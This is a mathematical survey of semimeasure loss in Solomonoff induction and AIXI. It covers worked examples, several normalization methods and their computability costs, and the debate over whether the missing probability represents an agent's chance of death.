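# Missing probability in universal induction and AIXI, and whether it measures the chance of death

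## Semimeasures and where their missing probability comes from

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its ideal predictor treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses this predictor to choose the action with the highest expected reward at each step. No computer can run either exactly, but theorists use them as reference points for learning and acting without limits on computing power.

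In both universal induction and AIXI, the probabilities of all the possible next observations add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Other researchers interpret it as a form of ignorance, or as a mathematical by-product with no meaning of its own. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact understanding of how the probability is lost.

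### Random programs as a source of predictions

The basic task is sequence prediction. Symbols, such as bits, arrive one at a time, and after each finite string x a predictor gives a probability to each possible next symbol. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) notes that one can try to encode other learning problems as sequences of this kind. A predictor can be described by a function ν that gives each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The probability it gives to symbol a after x is then ν(xa)/ν(x). For example, someone who expects fair coin flips has ν(x) = 2⁻ⁿ for every string of n bits, and so gives each possible next bit probability 1/2.

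Solomonoff wanted a ν for someone who does not know what produces the data. His idea was to take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, feed it random bits in place of a program and ask how likely each output is. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, describes the set-up as a universal Turing machine with a one-way output tape and a randomly coded one-way input tape. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes the resulting probability as

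M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Only minimal programs count. If p already prints x, then p followed by further bits adds nothing new.) Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs dominate the sum. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out.

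M is interesting because of a convergence theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose that some computable probability distribution μ generates the data. Then the squared errors of M's predictions, summed over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most (½ ln 2)·K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Because this total is finite, the errors must converge to zero. The theorem holds for every computable μ, even though M has no information about μ except the data.

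By Solomonoff's own account, his 1964 papers contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous version. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970), Zvonkin and Levin defined a "process" as a partial computable function from strings to strings, where extending the input may extend the output but never changes what is already there. The machine that carries out such a process is now called a monotone machine. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), Wood, Sunehag and Hutter define it as a computer with a one-way read-only input tape, a one-way write-only output tape, and an unrestricted work tape. Because the machine can't change a symbol it has written to the output tape, once the output begins with x, it always will, which gives M(x) a clear meaning.

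Zvonkin and Levin then considered every distribution that can be produced by feeding random bits to such a process, and proved that one of them is universal, meaning that for each such distribution Q there is a constant C such that C times the universal distribution is at least Q on every string. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English version of his January 1971 dissertation, Levin (2010) lists "universal probability" as his own addition to a family of about ten quantities related to complexity. These distributions covered finite as well as infinite sequences from the beginning, because a process may stop printing.

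### How a program that falls silent loses probability

A *semimeasure* is a function ν that gives each finite string x a number ν(x) ≥ 0, with ν(x) at least as large as the sum of ν(xa) over all next symbols a. On the empty string its value is at most 1, and usually exactly 1. An ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences satisfies the same condition with equality everywhere, because a sequence that begins with x must go on with some symbol. That is a *proper measure*. For a semimeasure the difference may be positive, and it has a name, the *semimeasure loss* at x:

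L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa).

Dividing by ν(x) gives the *conditional loss*, the share of probability missing from the prediction of the next symbol once x has occurred:

L(x)/ν(x) = 1 − Σₐ ν(a | x).

The literature is inconsistent in its terms and notation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call L(x) the "semimeasure loss". Martin and colleagues call the conditional quantity the "instantaneous measure loss" and also write it as L. The two quantities are equal only where ν(x) = 1 or where no probability is missing. For a long string, ν(x) is usually tiny, so the conditional loss can be large even when L(x) is small.

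In a minimal example, a monotone machine reads at most two random bits. If the first bit is 0, it runs program A, which prints 000… forever. If the bits are 10, it runs program B, which prints 00 and then nothing. If the bits are 11, it runs program C, which prints 0111… forever. The bits are fair coin flips, so A runs with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Let ξ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x.

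All three programs start with 0, so ξ(0) = 1. C then prints 1, which gives ξ(01) = 1/4, while A and B print another 0, which gives ξ(00) = 3/4. No probability is missing yet, since 3/4 and 1/4 add up to 1. A prints 0 as its third symbol, so ξ(000) = 1/2, and no program prints 1 after 00, so ξ(001) = 0. B prints nothing after 00, so its weight counts toward ξ(00) but toward neither extension. Therefore L(00) = 3/4 − 1/2 − 0 = 1/4, and the conditional loss is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

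| String x | ξ(x) | Programs that agree with x | L(x) | Conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 3/4 | A, B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/4 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1/2 | A | 0 | 0 |

After 00, this predictor gives probability 2/3 to another 0 and probability 0 to a 1, so the remaining 1/3 is missing. If a third 0 arrives, it rules out B. From then on, A gives probability 1 to each next 0, and no probability is missing.

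L(00) is 1/4 regardless of why B stops producing output. After printing 00, B might halt, enter an endless loop without writing another symbol, or keep reading input bits to no effect. The output is 00 in every case. For the universal M, Hutter attributes the missing probability both to programs that stop after printing x and to programs that continue forever without further output. A semimeasure records only what reaches the output tape, so it does not distinguish between the two.

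Halting and looping forever are very different for anyone trying to compute ξ. Someone running a program can see it halt, but at every finite time an endless loop looks like a long calculation that may still print something. Suppose B prints 00, then simulates another program Q, and goes on printing zeros if Q ever halts. If Q halts after a billion steps, B's full output is 000…, the true value of ξ(000) is 3/4, and no probability is lost. If Q runs forever, ξ(000) is 1/2 and the loss is 1/4. Someone who estimates ξ(000) by running the programs will soon reach 1/2, and may then wait forever to find out whether the estimate will rise to 3/4.

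A quantity like ξ(000) is *lower semicomputable*, meaning a program can approximate it from below with estimates that only rise, but one can never tell how close they are. The loss is harder to approximate because it is a difference between two such quantities. Its estimates rise when the estimate of ν(x) rises and fall when the estimates for the extensions rise. They converge, which makes the loss *limit computable*, but they don't give a guaranteed upper or lower bound at any finite time.

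### Why the silent programs stay in the mixture

We can define a mixture over only the programs that print forever, which excludes B and programs like it, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it prints forever. Such a test, applied to the program that contains Q, would reveal whether Q halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every Q. Wyeth and Hutter give the same reason for keeping every lower semicomputable semimeasure among the predictors.

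A cautious filter could admit only programs with a proof that they print forever, even though this would exclude some that do. No probability would then be missing, but universality would be lost too, by a diagonal argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose that a computable proper measure ρ dominates every computable measure μ, meaning that for each μ there is a constant c > 0 with ρ(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for all x. Solomonoff's convergence theorem rests on this property. We can then build a sequence by repeatedly computing ρ's prediction and appending a bit to which ρ gives a probability below 0.6. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1, and the margin above 1/2 leaves room for rounding errors. The sequence is computable because ρ is, so the measure μ that puts all its probability on this sequence is computable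 too. After n bits, μ gives the string probability 1 and ρ gives it less than 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. So no constant c > 0 satisfies the inequality for all n, and ρ does not dominate μ. Hutter states a more general result, that even a semimeasure cannot dominate all computable measures if an algorithm can compute it to any desired accuracy.

A proper measure cannot escape the diagonal argument by being only lower semicomputable. Its probabilities for all strings of length n add up to exactly 1, so rising estimates for all the other strings give a falling upper bound for the remaining one. The lower and upper bounds converge, which makes the measure fully computable, and the diagonal argument then applies. Under a semimeasure the total is unknown, so we can't compute upper bounds that converge to the true probability in this way. Building the hostile sequence requires confirming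 that some next bit has low probability, but a low estimate now may still rise later.

So Levin's construction keeps everything. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, simply by listing their descriptions, and the distributions they produce from random bits are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures (apart from a technicality about the empty string). Their weighted sum,

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), with every weight w_ν positive and the weights adding up to at most 1,

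is the *universal mixture*. It dominates each of its members, and it is itself one of them. Wood and colleagues proved that universal mixtures and Solomonoff's random-program distributions form the same class, again apart from the empty string. Zvonkin and Levin gave the lack of a universal element among the computable measures as one of their reasons for bringing in the wider class. Sterkenburg concludes that the semimeasure is primarily a formal necessity on the way to a notion of computability weak enough to allow universal elements.

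Wood and colleagues show that the universal mixture loses some probability after every string. Let x have n symbols, and let p be any program whose output begins with x. Another program runs p until it has output n symbols and then stops. This program is longer than p by a fixed number of bits plus K(n), the length of the shortest self-delimiting description of n. Summing over these truncated programs gives a conditional loss of at least c·2^(−K(n)), where the constant c > 0 is the same for every x, so the bound depends only on the length of x. For a typical n the bound shrinks somewhat faster than 1/n, but for an n with a short description, such as a million, it is far larger than for the neighbouring numbers. The argument depends on having a mixture over everything, since Wood and colleagues also build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others but loses nothing at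 its first symbol.

The conditional loss at each step is the probability that the machine's random input will never produce another symbol. According to the abstract of a 2008 paper by Solomonoff, the expected sum of these losses over all steps is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity of the distribution that actually generates the sequence. If that distribution takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total is at most about 69, even over infinitely many steps. The losses are above zero at every step, but because their expected total is finite, they must approach zero along a typical sequence.

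### A proper measure over finite and infinite strings

The missing probability can be assigned to finite strings. Program B's complete output is a string of two symbols, so a measure over infinite sequences cannot include it as an outcome. If finite strings also count as outcomes, the probabilities in the example sum to 1: 1/2 for the sequence 000…, 1/4 for the sequence 0111…, and 1/4 for the output 00 with nothing after it.

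This works for every semimeasure with value 1 on the empty string. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each such ν determines exactly one probability measure P over finite and infinite strings together for which

ν(x) = Σ_y P(xy) + P(all infinite sequences that begin with x),

where y runs over all finite strings, the empty one included. For this P they show that P(x) = L(x): the probability that the string is x and ends there equals the semimeasure loss at x. The proof is a routine application of Carathéodory's extension theorem, the standard tool for getting from the probabilities of simple events to those of complicated ones. In an example of theirs, ν is 1 on the empty string and 2^(−n−1) on every string of n ≥ 1 bits. Half of the probability then sits on the empty string, and the other half spreads evenly over the infinite sequences, as if a machine tossed a coin to decide whether to start at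 all and then printed coin flips forever.

The idea goes back nearly to the start of the subject. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, published in *Information and Control* in 1984, Levin (2026) introduces semimeasures through random partial processes, whose sequences may stop after a finite number of terms.

P assigns the lost quarter to the string 00 but leaves open what it means for 00 to be the whole outcome. Wyeth and Hutter set out two ways to interpret program B. It can be taken literally, as the hypothesis that the world delivers only two symbols, or as a faulty predictor that got two symbols right and offers no third prediction even though the sequence continues. Someone who chooses the second interpretation will want to give the missing third to the symbols that might come next, for instance by normalization, which rescales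 the predictions to add up to 1. The semimeasure and P are the same under both interpretations, so a theorem about P cannot show which one is right.

### Agents, actions and percepts

A predictor only watches. An agent acts as well, and the definitions need one more ingredient. At each step t the agent chooses an *action* aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which consists of an observation and usually a reward. The record of actions and percepts so far is the *history*, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history. An environment ν gives the probability of a series of percepts for a given series of actions, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). It is a *chronological semimeasure* if, whatever the actions are,

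ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ Σ ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁),

with the sum over all possible next percepts eₜ₊₁. "Chronological" means that a percept cannot depend on later actions. In terms of machines, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe them, the program reads the actions up to time t before it prints eₜ. The conditional loss now belongs to a history h together with an action a: it is 1 minus the sum of ν(e | ha) over all percepts e.

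*AIμ* knows the true environment μ and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under μ. *AIXI* does not know μ, so it maximizes expected reward under a universal mixture of chronological semimeasures. Each environment ν in the mixture starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), and AIXI updates the weights as percepts come in. AIXI is outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The environment affects AIXI only through percepts, so nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy.

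An agent that chooses actions can seek out or avoid missing probability. Suppose it can press one of two buttons at each step. Environment E returns a percept after every press. Environment F does the same until the agent first presses the right button, and from then on it outputs nothing. If the agent's mixture gives E weight 3/4 and F weight 1/4, its conditional loss is 0 for the left button and 1/4 for the right. If E is the true environment, AIμ in the same position has no loss for either button, so the 1/4 comes only from the mixture agent's uncertainty. If F is the true environment, AIμ has a conditional loss of 1 for the right button. In F, pressing that button ends the interaction for either agent, because a policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, and no percept follows.

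## Ways of redistributing the missing probability

Solomonoff saw the missing probability as a defect to fix. His method rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. Hutter traces this method to the same 1978 paper as the convergence theorem. Several other methods exist, and different methods can give different probabilities from the same semimeasure.

### Solomonoff normalization

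For a semimeasure ν, Solomonoff normalization builds a proper measure ν_norm one symbol at a time. It starts with ν_norm = 1 on the empty string and continues with

ν_norm(xa) = ν_norm(x) · ν(xa) / Σ_b ν(xb),

where b runs over all possible next symbols. The ratios between the predictions stay the same. If ν gives probability 0.6 to a 0 after x and probability 0.2 to a 1, the missing 0.2 goes to the two symbols in the ratio 3 to 1, and the normalized predictions are 0.75 and 0.25.

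The formula fails where ν gives every continuation of x probability zero, because the denominator is then zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, allows any probabilities in that case, such as equal ones for all symbols. The problem never arises for Solomonoff's M, because M gives every finite string a positive probability.

Normalization never lowers the probability of a string. On the empty string, ν_norm is 1 and ν is at most 1. Now suppose that ν_norm(x) ≥ ν(x) for some string x. Since ν(x) is at least Σ_b ν(xb), the same holds for ν_norm(x), so the factor ν_norm(x)/Σ_b ν(xb) is at least 1. Multiplying ν(xa) by this factor gives ν_norm(xa), which is therefore at least ν(xa). By induction this covers every string. For a universal mixture ξ it follows that ξ_norm(x) ≥ ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every computable measure μ, so universal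 dominance survives with the same constants. Solomonoff's convergence theorem then applies to the normalized predictor too, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. (Whether normalization actually improves the predictions is a separate dispute.)

We can also calculate how much normalization raises a string's probability. If ν is 1 on the empty string, then ν_norm(x) equals ν(x) divided by the product of (1 − conditional loss) over the proper prefixes of x. A conditional loss of 1/3 at one prefix therefore raises the probability of x by a factor of 3/2. When a computable distribution generates the data, the expected sum of the universal predictor's conditional losses is finite, so with probability 1 the total gain along the infinite sequence is a finite factor.

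### Removing the programs that stop

Instead of rescaling the predictions, one can throw out the programs that cause the loss. The *measure mixture*, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, credit to a 1983 work by Péter Gács, is

M̄(x) = lim Σ_y M(xy),

where y runs over all strings of length n and the limit takes n to infinity. A program that prints k symbols and then stops contributes to M(xy) only as long as xy has at most k symbols. As n grows, its contribution disappears, and M̄(x) ends up as the probability that a random program prints an infinite sequence beginning with x.

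M̄ loses no probability from one symbol to the next. It falls short of a proper measure only because its value on the empty string, the probability that a random program prints forever, is less than 1. Dividing by this constant gives a proper measure, the normalized measure mixture, which also dominates every computable measure μ. M(xy) is at least w_μ μ(xy), and the sum of μ(xy) over all y of length n is μ(x), so M̄(x) is at least w_μ μ(x). Dividing by a constant less than 1 preserves this bound.

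The two repairs give different probabilities in the three-program example, where A prints 000… with probability 1/2, B prints 00 and stops with probability 1/4, and C prints 0111… with probability 1/4. Solomonoff normalization gives the string 00 probability 3/4. The measure mixture leaves out B, so it gives 00 the value 1/2 and 01 the value 1/4. Dividing by their sum, 3/4, gives 00 probability 2/3 and 01 probability 1/3.

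The difference comes from B's first two symbols, which Solomonoff normalization still counts after B stops. A is then the only program with a prediction after 00, so the sequence 000… receives the full 3/4 that A and B had together. The normalized measure mixture leaves B out from the start, so A and C keep their original odds of 2 to 1. After a single 0, before any probability has gone missing, the odds on another 0 are therefore 3 to 1 under Solomonoff normalization and 2 to 1 under the normalized measure mixture. After 00, when B's probability has gone missing, both give a third 0 probability 1.

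The normalized measure mixture is P, the measure over finite and infinite strings, conditional on the output being infinite. Solomonoff normalization conditions each prediction only on at least one more symbol arriving, so programs that will stop later still contribute to the prediction.

### Normalizing each component

A universal mixture is a weighted sum of semimeasures, so one could also normalize each semimeasure before taking the weighted sum. This generally gives a different result from normalizing the sum. Wyeth and Hutter describe Solomonoff normalization as roughly ignoring the components that give no prediction and reweighting the available predictions. A component that gives a partial prediction then counts only partially.

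For example, suppose D and E are components with weight 1/2 each after some string x. D gives probability 1/2 to a 0 and otherwise prints nothing, while E always prints a 1. The mixture gives 1/4 to a 0 and 1/2 to a 1, which Solomonoff normalization rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. If we normalize D first, it gives probability 1 to a 0, and the mixture gives 1/2 to each symbol. D's missing probability therefore reduces its influence on the prediction only when we normalize after mixing.

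Program B is harder to handle because it has no predictions after 00 to rescale. If we fill the gap with fair coin flips, the mixture gives 000 probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and 001 probability 1/8, although none of the three programs prints 001. This error shrinks if zeros keep coming. B's share of the weight falls from 1/3 after 00 to 1/5 after 000 and 1/9 after 0000, because A gives each zero probability 1 and the coin flips give it 1/2.

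More seriously, the result depends on how we write the mixture as a sum. Suppose we combine A and B into one component with weight 3/4, which runs A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. This leaves the mixture ξ unchanged. But after normalization, the combined component assigns probability 1 to a 0 after 00, so 000 gets probability 3/4 instead of 5/8. Solomonoff normalization and the measure mixture don't have this problem, because both depend only on the values of ξ.

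### Completions chosen by a reflective oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) completes each program differently. The paper is about agents that predict each other, where a simulation of one agent may have to simulate the other in turn and never finish. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. Each question is whether a program T, given a history x, outputs a 1 with probability greater than a threshold p. T itself may consult the oracle, even about T.

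The oracle can avoid self-referential paradoxes by answering at random. For example, T could query the oracle about whether T is more likely to output a 1 than a 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition permits any answer at that threshold.

The oracle may also give any answer in the gap left by non-halting programs. Suppose that T outputs a 1 with probability 0.5, outputs a 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7, but is free in between. A binary search over p finds the point where the answers switch, and this point becomes the completed probability of a 1. It can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, so the missing 0.2 may go to the 1, to the 0, or partly to each. Leike and colleagues point out that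 a program that runs another one gets the same completion as the program it runs. This consistency matters for a universal program, which runs all the others.

The original construction covered only binary outputs. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend it to larger alphabets, so that it can handle an agent's actions and percepts directly. They also note that two programs with the same semimeasure can receive different completions, so a completion depends on both the program and the oracle.

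Unlike monotone machines, these programs take the history as input and output one symbol, so the probability of each next symbol is lower semicomputable. According to Leike and colleagues, the resulting class of semimeasures is smaller than the one in Solomonoff's mixture but still contains all computable measures. B can be written as a program that outputs 0 on the first two steps and runs forever when its input is 00. Depending on the oracle, its completed probability q of a 1 after 00 can be anything from 0 to 1. If we mix the completed programs with their original weights, the results compare as follows.

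| Method | Probability of 00 | Probability of 000 | Probability of 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Normalized measure mixture | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, B and C normalized separately, coin flips for B | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| A, B and C completed by an oracle | 3/4 | (3 − q)/4 | q/4 |

### The cost in computability

Because of the diagonal argument, every repair that produces a proper measure and keeps dominance loses lower semicomputability. The result's level of computability depends on the method, and Leike and Hutter worked it out for the different versions of Solomonoff's prior.

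Solomonoff normalization weakens the computability of the probabilities of whole strings, since M is lower semicomputable and M_norm is only limit computable. It does not change the computability level of predictions. A prediction is a ratio, M(xa)/M(x), and Leike and Hutter prove that even without normalization these ratios are limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

The measure mixture is harder to approximate. Confirming that M̄(x) is greater than a number q requires confirming, for every length, that the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of that length is greater than q. There are infinitely many of these checks, and each may take arbitrarily long. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines no program can approximate M̄ even in the limit. For instance, their construction can encode whether program number n halts on every input, which is harder to decide than the ordinary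 halting problem. They add a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on one input after another, printing another zero each time a run halts. It prints forever exactly if program n halts on every input. The rest of the machine treats each string and its bitwise opposite alike, so comparing M̄ on the string 1…10 and on its opposite 0…01 reveals whether the added program prints forever. The normalized measure mixture has the same problem, since it differs from M̄ only by a constant factor.

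Leike and Hutter think that an ideal predictor should be at least limit computable, because this is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate. The measure mixture is not limit computable, at least for the machines in their proof. Normalizing the components separately gives a limit-computable predictor if coin flips fill the gaps. To approximate it, one can run the first k components for k steps, use coin flips wherever a component has not yet produced a prediction, and let k grow. The oracle completions can also be limit computable, since Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, and Wyeth and colleagues prove the same for larger alphabets.

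### Why not mix over limit-computable measures?

If limit computability is good enough, semimeasures seem unnecessary. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts the normalized prior should not simply use a mixture over all limit-computable measures. The components of this mixture are already proper measures, so no probability would be missing.

The mixture exists, but it isn't limit computable. Hutter states that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. Sterkenburg similarly argues that the diagonal argument works again at this level, with an oracle for the halting problem, and at every level above it. M_norm, by contrast, is limit computable and dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

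This answers the question only for someone who doesn't mind that M_norm, unlike M, lies outside the class it was built from. Hutter doesn't mind, because he thinks prediction depends on the mixture being computable in some sense, and membership is not important in itself. Sterkenburg would presumably reply that a predictor nobody can compute hardly counts as a method. He argues that if we don't require the predictor to be computable, we might as well mix over the computable measures. That gives a proper predictor directly, and he finds it more natural to assume that a computable measure generates the data than that a semimeasure does.

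Reflective oracles offer a way to have both properties. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the class of all measures that a fixed oracle produces by completing programs. One member of this class dominates all the others, and it is limit computable if the oracle is. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because the class leaves out some limit-computable measures. The diagonal argument fails because the oracle may randomize. Kusum notes that the obstruction returns for every deterministic oracle. But the class depends on the oracle, and nothing in the theory determines which oracle is the right one.

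Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and the example supports them, since the methods make different assumptions about things the semimeasure doesn't determine. Solomonoff normalization assumes that another symbol always comes, and that a program's failure to output one is no evidence about which symbol it will be. The measure mixture requires the stronger assumption that a program that will eventually stop producing output was wrong from the start, however well it has predicted so far. Normalizing the components separately distributes each component's missing probability in proportion to its other predictions, which doesn't work for a component like B that has none. A reflective oracle requires only consistency between programs that run each other. One can also keep the set of all possible redistributions, called the core, instead of choosing one.

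All of these methods put the missing probability on some continuation of the sequence. The measure P leaves it on the finite string instead, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an equivalent completion that adds a symbol ⊥ to mean "nothing more comes". This completion is unique, but only because it assumes that the sequence can end.

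## The dispute over whether normalization is needed

When a computable distribution generates the whole sequence, Solomonoff's predictor converges to the true probabilities with or without normalization, so the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer either version. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) raises a case the theorem does not cover. In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11…, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable rule. Hutter remarked that any child would soon predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would.

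Online classification has the same form. A learner sees a picture of a character, predicts its label, then sees the correct label and the next picture. The labels may follow a fairly simple rule even if no computable distribution generates the pictures. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the normalized predictor learns such a rule, while the unnormalized one can fail to. This surprised them because, as far as they knew, every other result about Solomonoff prediction held for both versions.

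### Why the normalized predictor learns the repeated bits

Let f be an algorithm that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose f always halts, and on a given sequence it makes infinitely many predictions, all of them correct. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the probabilities the normalized predictor gives to these predicted bits converge to 1, even if the remaining bits are arbitrary.

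The proof compares a string x, which ends in the bit that f correctly predicts, with x′, which is x with its last bit flipped. Because f always halts, an algorithm can run a program and cut off its output at the first bit that contradicts f. This turns every program whose output begins with x′ into one that prints exactly x′ and halts, so M(x′) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x′)). Flipping the last bit changes K by at most a constant, so the same bound holds with K(x) in place of K(x′), for a different constant. But M(x) also includes every program that prints x and then continues, and Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved that 2^(−K(x))/M(x) goes to zero along every infinite sequence. Therefore M(x′)/M(x) goes to zero too.

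Normalization doesn't change this ratio, so the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero in both versions of the predictor. The normalized predictor has to give all the remaining probability to the right bit, whereas the unnormalized one can leave some of it missing.

### Why the unnormalized predictor can fail

Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which this happens. They first find a string that is easy to produce but has no likely continuation. To do this, they choose a number n, start with the empty string, and run a program that approximates M from below. Whenever the estimate for the string extended by one bit rises above 2^(−n), they append the other bit instead. Each step excludes more than 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2^n steps. Neither continuation of the final string, z, has probability above 2^(−n),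 because otherwise the procedure would have added another bit.

Yet z is fairly likely, because a short program can carry out this procedure and print each bit as it goes. The program only needs to contain n, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). For n = 100, ignoring constants, K(n) is at most about 14 bits. M(z) is then at least 2^(−14), while the two continuations together have at most 2^(−99), so nearly all the probability at z is missing. The program that prints z never halts, because it keeps running until another estimate crosses the threshold, and none ever does.

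The second step strings such blocks together, with n growing fast enough that the earlier blocks don't matter. The conditional loss at the ends of the blocks then comes arbitrarily close to 1. The final step doubles every bit. Each program that stopped after some bit of the original sequence has a counterpart that prints all the earlier bits twice and this bit once, then waits for the next bit before going on. Its weight goes missing where the repeated bit is due. At these positions the conditional loss may be small for long stretches, but it exceeds some fixed δ > 0 infinitely often.

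For every program that prints an odd-numbered bit, a slightly longer program prints it and immediately adds a copy, so the probability of the repeated bit always stays above some constant c > 0. The wrong bit's probability goes to zero, so the right bit is eventually always more likely. Lattimore and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to guess the next bit can therefore use either predictor, normalized or not.

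The failure matters more on the death reading, which takes the conditional loss to be the probability that the percept stream ends now. On that reading, this predictor keeps assigning a probability of at least δ to an end that never comes. If δ is 0.1, the predictor's own probabilities give the sequence less than a 1 in 37,000 chance of surviving 100 such moments. Even after it survives them, the chance of an end at the next such moment is again at least 0.1, because each new block brings in new programs that stop there.

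Admittedly, this sequence was constructed for the purpose. Under any computable distribution, the total loss is finite with probability 1, so sequences like this one have probability zero.

### Dependence on the universal semimeasure

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, suspect that the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures and not for others. Lattimore and colleagues write that their results hold for every universal machine. The two statements are compatible because a universal machine of the usual kind reproduces every other machine exactly, including where that machine's programs stop. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, and domination alone doesn't require the same losses.

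A small change to M is enough to confirm their suspicion for the repeated bits. The change replaces M(x) with M(x0) + M(x1) on every string x of odd length in which each even-numbered bit so far repeats the one before it. The result is still a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it still dominates every other one because it is smaller than M by at most the constant factor c. But no probability is missing where a repeated bit is due, so it learns this pattern without normalization.

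The change is tailored to one pattern, and the resulting semimeasure is no longer a universal mixture, because universal mixtures lose some probability after every string. It is still a problem for interpreting missing probability as the chance of death, because two semimeasures can both satisfy the condition behind Solomonoff's convergence theorem and differ forever in whether they imply a danger that the sequence will end.

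### How fast the errors shrink

The 2011 proof relies on a theorem by Lempp and others that Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. Their own October 2026 paper fills this gap with a different proof and also gives rates of convergence. They measure the error at each bit the pattern determines as the normalized probability of the wrong bit.

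Let k be the length of a program that decides whether a string fits the pattern. The sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most a constant times k⁴·4^k. Since this sum is finite, the errors go to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the bound can be improved from exponential to polynomial in k.

The sum of the errors can grow without limit even when the sum of their squares is finite. For example, if the errors are of size 1/n, their squares add up to about 1.64, but their plain sum passes 14 after a million steps and keeps growing without limit. For some computable patterns, there are infinitely many strings on which the plain sum is at least a constant times log N/(log log N)², where N is the length of the string. This follows from a proof in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes…* (Andreev and Kumok, 2014). Up to a constant factor, the quantity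 in the title is the same ratio 2^(−K(x))/M(x) that the 2011 proof relies on. This ratio goes to zero along every sequence, but on some sequences it does so slowly enough that its sum is infinite.

Classification is easier. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of distinguishing black-and-white films from colour films by their video files. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex, and Solomonoff's original bound depends on their combined complexity. They prove that if a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, whatever the films are. For k = 20, the factor 4^k in the general bound is about a trillion, while k³ is 8,000. The proof uses an idea from the halving algorithm, in which a learner follows the majority of the remaining rules and so discards at least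 half of them with every mistake. The plain sum can still diverge, even for a rule that labels every input 0.

Whether the predictor also has to predict the inputs makes a large difference. In an appendix, Bauwens and Kuznetsov study a universal semimeasure that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its total error on the labels, including the missing probability, is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even without normalization and even if the inputs follow no computable rule. AIXI's mixture likewise takes actions as given, so an agent's erratic behaviour cannot make the loss persist when a computable rule determines its percepts. But AIXI does have to predict observations, so a stream of percepts with incomputable parts could presumably reproduce the 2011 failure.

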